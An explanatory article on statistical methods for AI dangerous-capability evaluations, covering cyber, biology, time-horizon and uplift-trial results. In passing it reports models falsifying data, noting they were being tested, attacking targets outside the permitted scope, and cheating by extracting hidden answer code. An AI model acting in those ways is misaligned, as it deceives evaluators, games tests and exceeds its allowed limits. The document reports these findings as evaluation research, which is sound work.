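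On Sandbox Bench, an internal test with 22 software targets, Astra broke into 10 targets and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one. Wilson intervals for the two rates run from 27% to 65% and from 1% to 22%, so each rate is quite uncertain, but there is strong evidence that Astra's is higher. Because both models faced the same targets, they can be compared with an exact paired test, which uses only the targets that only one model broke into. The two-sided p-value is 0.004 if Astra also broke into Sol's one target and 0.012 if it did not.

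OpenAI's experts also set Astra to attack real products in a laboratory, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. One success is enough to meet a threshold based on whether a model *can* do something, just as one success removed the point mass at zero in the earlier example. But the definition also refers to "many" systems. OpenAI describes two successes from "several" such trials and gives no total, so readers can't estimate even a rough success rate.

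The outside testers at Irregular reported more complete counts. On their hardest suite, FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven in the top "Elite" class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Zero out of seven is weak evidence of inability, because even if the seven are a fair sample of such challenges, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on Astra's solve rate is 35%. OpenAI's own trials, with up to 64 copies of the model working together for many hours, did produce successful attacks on hardened software. The two results don't contradict each other, since both the targets and the effort differed, but they show that it would have been risky to treat Irregular's zero as an upper bound on what Astra can do.

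In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once and Sol solved 6. This gap could easily be due to chance. Even if Astra solved every scenario that Sol did, a paired test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. The average success rates per attempt, 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol, carry more information because they include the repeated attempts.

### Percentages set against a line

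OpenAI's biology assessment looks more like the developer's problem, because it compares test scores with numerical thresholds. OpenAI treats a model as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Four tests are relevant to this level, and each has what OpenAI calls an indicative threshold, usually the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four, and OpenAI classified it as High as a precaution.

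The result on one of the three depends on what counts as a success. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that is hard to find in writing, and the threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, or 38 correct answers, but it also declined to answer many questions fully. OpenAI counts every refusal as a success because a model that refuses may know the answer, and this raises the score to 90%, or 54 of 60. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran separate biology tests on Astra, leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 of 44 on OpenAI's test.

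Under a uniform prior, and treating the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, the three methods give very different probabilities that Astra's true rate is above 80%:

| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Score | Probability above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 38 of 60 | 0.1% |
| Leave out | 38 of 44 | 82% |
| Count as successes | 54 of 60 | 97% |

With 60 questions, switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior would change the first and last of these probabilities by less than one percentage point. The scoring rule matters far more here than the choice between intervals and posteriors. OpenAI reports the score both with and without its adjustment.

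The thresholds are also estimates. For TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores from 12 experts with doctorates, which it gives as 36.4% without an interval. If the 12 are a random sample of such experts, there is a 0.8^12, or 7%, chance that all of them score below the true 80th percentile. Astra's score of 48.4% may well be above the true 80th percentile, but an interval for that score alone would leave out the uncertainty in the threshold.

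The thresholds for the Critical level in biology rest on judgement. OpenAI set three of the four after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says each was difficult to set. Astra fell short of all four, some by a wide margin. For example, it scored at most 0.45 on a test of predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells, where the threshold was 0.75.

An interval matters most when a result falls below a threshold, because the result can be used to conclude that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI tested whether Astra could find the causes of 41 real bugs in its own research experiments, which had taken its researchers hours to days. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), below the indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. The Wilson interval runs from 63% to 88%, so it would exclude the threshold only if the threshold is higher than about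 88%. OpenAI also used four other tests in judging that Astra isn't High in this area.

### Where error bars do appear

The Astra card contains 95% confidence intervals, mainly for tests of safeguards. Astra resisted 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, with an interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. OpenAI also used Wilson intervals in a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). One part of that test ran 50 software tasks three times each. If OpenAI applied Wilson's formula to the pooled runs without correcting for the grouping of runs by task, the intervals are too narrow.

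In its tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour, OpenAI leaves out very sparse results, and considers some results unreliable if there are fewer than three positive cases. In another comparison, it attributes one model's apparent lead mostly to two cases that the monitor missed, and doesn't count this as a real difference. A minimum count stops readers from drawing conclusions from very few cases. However, it would be a poor rule for dangerous capabilities, where a safety team may need to know whether there were zero, one or two successes.

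More runs don't always lead to a firmer conclusion. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The Wilson interval for Astra is narrow, at 0.11% to 0.27%. Yet Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of all samples included such statements.

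Other developers' charts often show error bars, but readers can't always interpret them. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) finds that the bars usually extend one standard error each way. Google DeepMind reported a mathematics system's accuracy this way. Anthropic stated that it computed the bars on some recent results by "bootstrap sampling within problems", but not whether they showed a standard error or a confidence interval. The only 95% intervals Arawjo had come across were from METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. The Astra card is another exception because it labels its intervals.

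A bar of one standard error each way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, even when the normal approximation holds, but readers tend to take two bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. If two such bars have the same length and just touch, the p-value is about 0.16. If they are 95% intervals instead, it is about 0.006. A reader who doesn't know whether a chart shows standard errors or 95% intervals can therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the evidence for a difference.

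Anthropic has also stated safety conclusions as comparisons with its own earlier models. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins the assessment under the company's safety policy with the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new models match or exceed Claude Mythos 5 on the company's internal cyber tests.

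Comparisons like these don't need an absolute threshold, but "not more capable" is hard to support with few runs. If an old and a new model each succeed in three of ten runs, the 95% credible interval for the difference in their success rates, using independent uniform priors, extends from about −36 to +36 percentage points. Anthropic compares models on far more than ten runs of one task, but for any single long task with few runs, a matching score is weak evidence that the new model is no better.

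### Two Bayesian analyses

Google published a Bayesian analysis in December 2024. In *LearnLM* (2024), the company compared its LearnLM model, a version of Gemini adapted for teaching, with three other models. Teachers and other education experts played students in 49 scenarios and held 2,360 conversations with the models. A second group of experts made 10,192 assessments of the conversations, with about three experts assessing each pair of conversations. They preferred LearnLM to all three other models, by an average of 31% over OpenAI's GPT-4o on the team's scale of preference strength.

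The team chose Bayesian statistics because they give the probability of a hypothesis directly and make uncertainty easy to interpret. It used hierarchical regressions because each expert rated each model several times. The main analysis section doesn't name the priors and refers readers to an appendix for the methods. With over 10,000 assessments, a reasonable prior would probably have had little effect on the averages. The study is therefore a precedent for a developer reporting Bayesian results, but not for reporting a dangerous capability from ten runs. The study also had no threshold to apply.

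In their announcement of AISI's HiBayES framework, Luettgau and colleagues present results only from public benchmarks, with 95% highest-density intervals. They make no claims about the capabilities that developers report for their models, but suggest that the framework could later help predict the results of studies with human participants. AISI's published demonstrations of HiBayES don't show that the institute uses it in safety verdicts.

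In AISI's simulated cyber tests for the Astra card, Astra attacked software suppliers outside the permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The card gives these results as counts. AISI also estimated how difficult a mathematics problem Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning, and its chart shows a 95% bootstrap interval for that estimate. Neither the counts nor the estimate comes with a prior or posterior, although AISI may use HiBayES internally.

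The table sets these results side by side.

| Evaluation | Data | Figure reported | Prior | Role in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sandbox Bench | 22 targets | 10 solved, 1 by the previous model | none stated | supports "Critical" in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, expert-supervised attacks | a browser and an operating system described | success and hours taken | none stated | supports "Critical" |
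| Irregular, long attack scenarios | 10 scenarios | 9 solved at least once, 59% average success | none stated | outside evidence on cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, laboratory know-how | 60 questions | 63.3%, or 90% with refusals as successes | none stated | compared with 80%, supports "High" in biology |
| OpenAI, research debugging | 41 bugs | 78.05% | none stated | below threshold, supports "not High" in self-improvement |
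| OpenAI, resistance to trick prompts | fixed sets of prompts | percentage with 95% confidence interval | none stated | describes one layer of safeguards |
| AISI, out-of-scope attacks | 499 and 500 runs | 60 and 2 attacks | none stated | evidence on alignment, no numerical threshold |
| AISI, 32-step network attack | 10 runs per model version | 3 and 6 completed | a count needs none | shows progress between versions |
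| Luettgau and colleagues, GAIA | 165 tasks, ten runs each | 95% highest-density intervals | stated in the paper | demonstration of the method |
| *LearnLM* | 10,192 expert assessments | estimates from Bayesian regressions | not in the main analysis section | product comparison, no safety verdict |

### What official guidance asks for

According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask for confidence intervals and for steps to reduce the errors of automated judges, but don't recommend particular methods for small samples. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidelines using the normal approximation, which gives an interval from 0% to 0% when a model fails all ten attempts.

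The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts credible intervals as well as confidence intervals. Arawjo notes that Keller and colleagues, who are statisticians at NIST, warn in the NIST report on statistical models that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method.

An evaluator asked for a "confidence interval" may also report one that depends on a prior. Arawjo's evalstats package calls all its ranges confidence intervals for simplicity, though some of its methods are Bayesian and, as he acknowledges, technically produce credible intervals. The label hardly matters with hundreds of items, but with 15 to 30, near the package's minimum, the prior can move a limit by several points, and a reader who sees only "95% CI" can't tell that a prior was used. Guidance writers could solve this by asking for the raw count,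 the name of the method and any prior.

### Three in ten, then six in ten

In April 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed 3 of 10 runs of a 32-step simulated network attack. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) had completed 6 of 10. The choice of analysis can strongly affect whether readers conclude from these counts that the model improved.

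Fisher's exact test starts by assuming that the two versions have the same success rate. Under this assumption, every way of distributing the nine successes among the 20 runs is equally likely. The older version gets three successes or fewer in 31,060 of the 167,960 possible ways, a probability of 18.5%. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.37.

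With independent uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(4, 8) for the older version and Beta(7, 5) for the newer one, which gives a 90.1% probability that the newer version has the higher rate. This figure comes from an exact count. Beta(4, 8) is the distribution of the fourth smallest of 11 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and Beta(7, 5) is that of the seventh smallest of another 11. The fourth number in the first set exceeds the seventh in the second only if the ten smallest of all 22 numbers include at most three from the first set. This happens in 64,141 of 646,646 equally likely cases, so the older version has the higher rate with probability 9.9%.

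Both calculations are correct, but they differ for two reasons. Fisher's two-sided test counts extreme results in both directions, while the posterior probability concerns only one, so 18.5% is the fairer figure to compare with 9.9%. The rest of the gap comes from the imagined runs that, by Altham's result, separate Fisher's test from an analysis with uniform priors.

With ten runs per version, the test would miss most real improvements, so "p = 0.37, not significant" doesn't show that the model didn't improve. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the test would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 12% of the time. If the same fractions had come from 30 runs of each version (9 and 18 successes), the p-value would have been 0.037.

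Readers may make the opposite mistake with "a 90% probability of improvement" and take it to mean that the success rate doubled. But the 95% credible interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +60 percentage points, and the probability that the newer version is at least 10 points better is a little under 80%. Even if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, about 13% of repeated comparisons would, by chance, give a posterior probability of at least 90% that the newer one is better.

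The 90% also depends on a prior that few evaluators would choose on reflection. Independent uniform priors treat two versions of the same model as unrelated and give zero probability to their having the same rate. Suppose an evaluator instead starts with a 50% probability that nothing relevant changed, so that both versions share one unknown rate. The results are only about 1.16 times as probable under two separate rates as under a shared one, so she should end up with 46% on no change, 48% on the newer version being better and 5% on the older one being better. Two different checkpoints are unlikely to have exactly equal rates, but very similar rates are plausible, and ten runs of each version can hardly distinguish equal rates from very similar ones.

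A chart with error bars of one standard error could make the improvement look more certain than either calculation does. The older version's bar would extend from 30% up to 44.49%, and the newer version's from 60% down to 44.51%. Many readers would take the lack of overlap, though tiny, as a clear win for the newer version.

The comparison between the two versions may not matter much for a safety policy with a fixed threshold. If the developer's 20% threshold applied to this attack, the newer version's six successes would be enough to conclude under either approach that its rate exceeds the threshold. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 26% to 88%, and the uniform prior gives a 99.8% probability that the rate is above 20%. The older version's three successes are not enough to tell whether its rate is above 20%, as in the running example. AISI published the counts, so a reader can check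 these results and repeat the comparison with a prior that treats the two versions as related.

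## What do METR's time-horizon intervals show about sparse long tasks?

AISI's ten runs per model version all took place on one simulated network. METR gives each AI model 228 tasks of very different lengths and summarizes the results as one number, the time horizon. Only five of the tasks would take a skilled human 16 hours or longer, so as models improve, the estimate for the strongest one depends on fewer tasks, and METR's intervals have become very wide.

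### From task lengths to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human time, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

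The AI model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the logistic curve that METR then fits:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is a slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

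METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With this β, the predicted chance of success falls slowly, from 98% on a one-minute task to 40% on a 24-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has none long enough for the curve to predict near-certain failure. The estimated 50% horizon therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve.

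### Resampling five long tasks

METR computes its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. The tasks belong to about 80 families of related tasks, with 1 to 20 tasks in each. For each AI model, METR repeats four steps many times:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each task drawn, draw from the model's runs with replacement.
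4. Refit the curve and record h.

The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded values. Because the procedure redraws tasks as well as runs, the interval reflects METR's choice of tasks, as an interval for generalized accuracy should. This matters because much of the variation is between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

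A bootstrap resamples only the existing tasks, and the number of long tasks varies between resamples. If the five longest tasks came from just two families, about 13% of resamples would contain neither family, and the fitted curve would extrapolate from shorter tasks. High upper limits come from resamples in which the long tasks that the model failed are rare or missing.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that very long tasks are scarce, that the times humans need for them are more often guesses, and that intervals "blow up" as models come close to solving the whole suite. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with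 an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Sparse data had already distorted the estimates when horizons were much shorter. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data once had only 14 samples between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at one- to two-hour tasks, but its horizon came out at 59 minutes because it solved none of the two- to four-hour tasks. For Opus 4.6, a few tasks raised the estimate instead. Its horizon drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, if METR leaves out the 34 public tasks. Most of that drop comes from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public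 tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

The order of the models can be more certain than the wide intervals suggest, because all the models are tested on nearly the same tasks. An unusually easy set of long tasks would raise every strong model's horizon. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. A paired comparison would instead resample the same tasks for two models and record the ratio of their horizons.

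### When the model cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol presented a different problem. In METR's June 2026 report on the model, cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The horizon depended on how METR scored those runs:

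| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Under the standard rule, the upper limit is 3.5 times the estimate. Switching from the first rule to the third multiplies the estimate by at least 24.

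Scoring had a larger effect than sampling error for two reasons. The bootstrap redraws runs that METR has scored, so it never turns a failure into a success. Random errors in separate tasks also partly cancel, while a scoring rule moves every affected run in the same direction. Many of the affected runs were on long tasks, where there was little other evidence. Excluding those runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

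A shallow curve strongly magnifies such a change. Suppose, as an invented example, that on 16-hour tasks a model succeeds without cheating in 45% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails in 25%. The success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 64% if the evaluator excludes those runs and 75% if cheating counts as success. With β fixed at 0.6, the curves through these three points have horizons of about 11, 43 and 100 hours. In a real fit, more successes on long tasks would probably also flatten the curve and spread the estimates further apart.

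Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks without cheating, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a leaked answer as equivalent to solving the task. Leaving it out assumes that the remaining runs are representative. For each cheating run, a Bayesian could assign a probability that an honest attempt would have succeeded, and average over the two outcomes. But the runs contain almost no information about that probability, so it would come almost entirely from the prior.

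METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The trend served as an informal prior whose width METR did not state.

### The prior inside a penalty

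METR's published intervals are frequentist, but until March 2026 the fit behind them contained something equivalent to a prior. A Bayesian who reports the posterior mode, the single most probable value, looks for the parameters that maximise

log-likelihood + log prior

Frequentists often use regularisation, which means maximising the log-likelihood minus a penalty that grows with the size of a coefficient β. This is the same as maximising the posterior if the penalty equals minus the log of the prior, apart from a constant. For a normal prior on β with mean zero and standard deviation s, the log prior is −β²/(2s²) plus a constant. A penalty of λβ² corresponds to s = 1/√(2λ), so a larger λ means a narrower prior.

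The same holds for the ten runs in the running example. With three successes, the log-likelihood is highest at θ = 30%. Adding ln θ + ln(1 − θ), which penalises rates near 0% and 100%, moves the maximum to 33%, which is the posterior mode under a Beta(2, 2) prior.

METR's fit maximised

C · (weighted log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

which amounts to a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero. A slope of zero would mean that a model does equally well on one-minute and one-day tasks, which nobody believes. METR described the penalty as a mistake, and the March post says that pulling slopes towards zero was not well motivated.

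The strength of this hidden prior depends on how the log-likelihood is scaled. With the weights the post lists, C = 10 would correspond to a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. A prior that wide would hardly affect a fit to 228 tasks. But METR's formula holds only up to a constant factor. The size of the effect suggests that the code scaled the weights down, which would make the prior much narrower.

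The penalty made every curve shallower. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data fix the left side of the curve, and a shallower slope moves the 50% point to the right. For weak models, the horizon tended to fall. On March 3, METR raised C to 100,000, which made the penalty negligible and cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine had reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. After the change, the estimate fell to about 12 hours and the upper limit to 66. The bootstrap could not have revealed the problem, because METR had applied the same penalty to every resample.

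The equivalence applies only to the estimate, so a bootstrap interval around it is still not a credible interval. Removing the penalty still leaves assumptions, because the unpenalised estimate is the posterior mode under a flat prior on h and β.

METR then tested a more sensible version of the same idea, partial pooling, which pulls each model's slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. Predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as the pull became stronger, and were best when all models shared one slope, which is complete pooling. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result in October 2026, finding that the shared slope beat METR's standard fit on all but one of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Complete pooling would have hidden the dangerous network in the earlier five-network example, but it seems to help here because it applies only to the slopes, and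 each AI model keeps its own horizon.

### Other choices in the analysis

The March post also reports how far other reasonable changes would move the 50% horizon:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Different success curve | down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Private tasks only | usually within 5% to 10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Cap on task lengths at 8 hours | down 10% to 15% for recent models |
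| Correction for noise in human times | down about 30% for the strongest models, possibly 0% to 60% |
| No weighting by family size, or no very short tasks | less than 10% |

Most of these changes lower recent estimates, but generally not below METR's intervals. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve assigns an extremely low probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A few careless errors on short tasks can therefore raise the estimate of how well a model handles long ones.

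The human times are also uncertain, although METR's fit treats them as exact. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably exaggerated, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest if its length was overestimated. But METR also ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Adding the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

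The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The growth rate is therefore better established than any one model's horizon, but a safety threshold would apply to the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian also replaced the straight-line relation between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all AI models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Their fuller statistical model allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and repeated runs of one task to have correlated results. They fitted it by maximum likelihood, so a hierarchical model of these data doesn't have to be Bayesian.

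### Bayesian reanalyses

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives the most detailed Bayesian treatment. It borrows a model from educational testing in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. The prior for a task's difficulty is centred on a linear function of the log of the time humans take, with a random deviation for each task. Ability follows a trend in release date, and the analysis estimates all these quantities jointly. Assuming exponential growth, the posterior median doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. METR's own estimate is about four months. The credible interval is too narrow, as the post acknowledges, because this analysis also treats human times as known.

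The choice of trend matters far more for forecasts. Several trends fit the existing data about equally well but give different dates for a 50% horizon of one month:

| Assumed growth of ability | Mean date | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth in horizons) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |

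A fourth trend, in which ability levels off, fits as well as the other three and almost never reaches a one-month horizon. Each interval is conditional on its trend being correct, so none covers the uncertainty about which trend to use. The author also tried a trend in which the horizon becomes infinite on some date, and the posterior for that date barely differed from the prior. Korenblit later fitted a trend with a bend in early 2024. It received 64% of the weight in a Bayesian combination with the straight line, a result he describes as a lean rather than a clear win.

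The author ran no prior sensitivity analysis, expecting priors to matter little with so much data. That expectation is plausible for the doubling time, but the 80% horizon depended heavily on how the analysis treated differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. A model might have an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. If its chance is 30% on a harder task of that length, it is 97% on one that is easier by the same amount on the log-odds scale, and those two average only 64%. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter for a randomly chosen task than for an average one. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the analysis gave roughly 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one, whereas METR's figure was 42 minutes.

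Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian version and also calculated the horizon for random tasks. His 80% horizons for the strongest models were about twice METR's, so the two Bayesian estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Barry's best guess was that the gap came from tasks whose length an expert had only estimated. The first analysis counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, while Barry handled those tasks separately. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times, so this choice most affects the estimates for the strongest models.

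Neither analysis gives a credible interval for Mythos to compare with METR's, but a rough calculation shows how a prior based on the trend would change the estimate. An evaluator might expect a horizon of 16 hours and be 95% sure that the true value is within a factor of two of that. If the evaluator treats METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours as a normal likelihood on the log scale, the posterior has a median of about 18 hours and a 95% interval of 10 to 31 hours. This interval is much narrower than METR's, but nearly two thirds of the weight in the estimate comes from the prior, so the evaluator could not use the result to test whether the trend had continued.

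### Estimates since September 2026

Mythos was still the last point on METR's chart when Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October. METR has meanwhile used other kinds of evidence. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and tested its capabilities on five tasks over ten business days. One task was a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update, that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update has appendices on estimating task difficulty and on diagnostics for the time horizon.

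## What did the two kinds of analysis say in trials of human uplift?

METR's time horizons describe AI models that work alone. For biological weapons, developers also want to know how much a model helps a person who could not otherwise do the work. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to one of two groups, called arms. One arm has AI models and the internet, and the other has only the internet. The estimand is the effect of model access on success, expressed either as a difference between the two success rates, such as 10 percentage points, or as their ratio, called a risk ratio.

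Uplift trials are small, partly because they are expensive. According to METR (2026), the largest trial in a physical laboratory cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants, and took a team of four more than a year. Safety also limits their size. OpenAI kept the number of participants in its 2024 trial low partly because each would learn something about biological threats. Successes are also rare in both arms, because the tasks are hard for novices and anyone who fails at one essential step fails the whole task. Researchers therefore have to compare two rates, each based on a handful of successes.

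### Nine successes among 153 people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Participants with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. One group could use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers.

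The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned to compare the arms with a normal-approximation test, but because so few people succeeded, they switched to Fisher's exact test before learning who was in which arm.

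The one-sided p-value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, the model arm would do at least this well about 76% of the time. The p-value is above one half because the model arm did slightly worse. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

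Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of a significant result (90% power). At the internet arm's actual success rate, they calculate that the power would be only 36% if models double the odds of success and 73% if models triple them. A trial would need roughly 440 people in each arm to have 90% power to detect doubled odds.

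### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

With 36% power, a trial would usually fail to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so "not significant" is weak evidence that models don't help. The counts provide slightly more information. Given nine successes in total, a split of four and five is 2.4 times as likely if models make no difference as if they double the odds, and about six times as likely as if they triple them. A reader who started with equal belief in "no effect" and "doubled odds" should end up about 70% confident in "no effect".

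The evidence is much stronger on the absolute scale. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes the 21.6 points the researchers had planned for. It also excludes the 15-point gap that outsiders predicted. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. Their median predictions were 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the model arm.

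Yet those predictions imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval for the ratio. The trial therefore ruled out the expected gain in percentage points, but it could not rule out the expected multiple, because novices did so poorly in both arms. The percentage-point difference is more useful for estimating how many extra people could succeed, while the ratio is more useful if a policy defines uplift as a multiple.

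### A model chosen after the results

To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues fitted Bayesian models to all five tasks. This was a post-hoc analysis, meaning that they chose it after seeing the results. In simplified notation, their preferred model is

logit P(person i succeeds at task j) = α_j + β_j · x_i + u_i

where x_i is 1 for people with AI models and 0 for the others. The term α_j sets how easy the task is, β_j is the effect of model access on that task, and u_i is the person's general skill. The model partially pools the α and β terms across tasks.

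The researchers describe the priors as "weakly informative", meaning that they softly keep the parameters within a reasonable range. The paper's text doesn't give their values, so a reader would have to look in the published code. The researchers used the posterior to simulate results for each participant and task and computed risk ratios.

For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that the ratio was above 1. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some uplift.

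The results for single tasks explain why these estimates point upward:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.29 |
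| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The primary analysis uses nine successes. The five tasks have 279 successes in total, 150 in the model arm and 129 in the other. The model arm did better on four of the five tasks, and under the Bayesian model, that arm's poor result on the full sequence is mostly due to chance.

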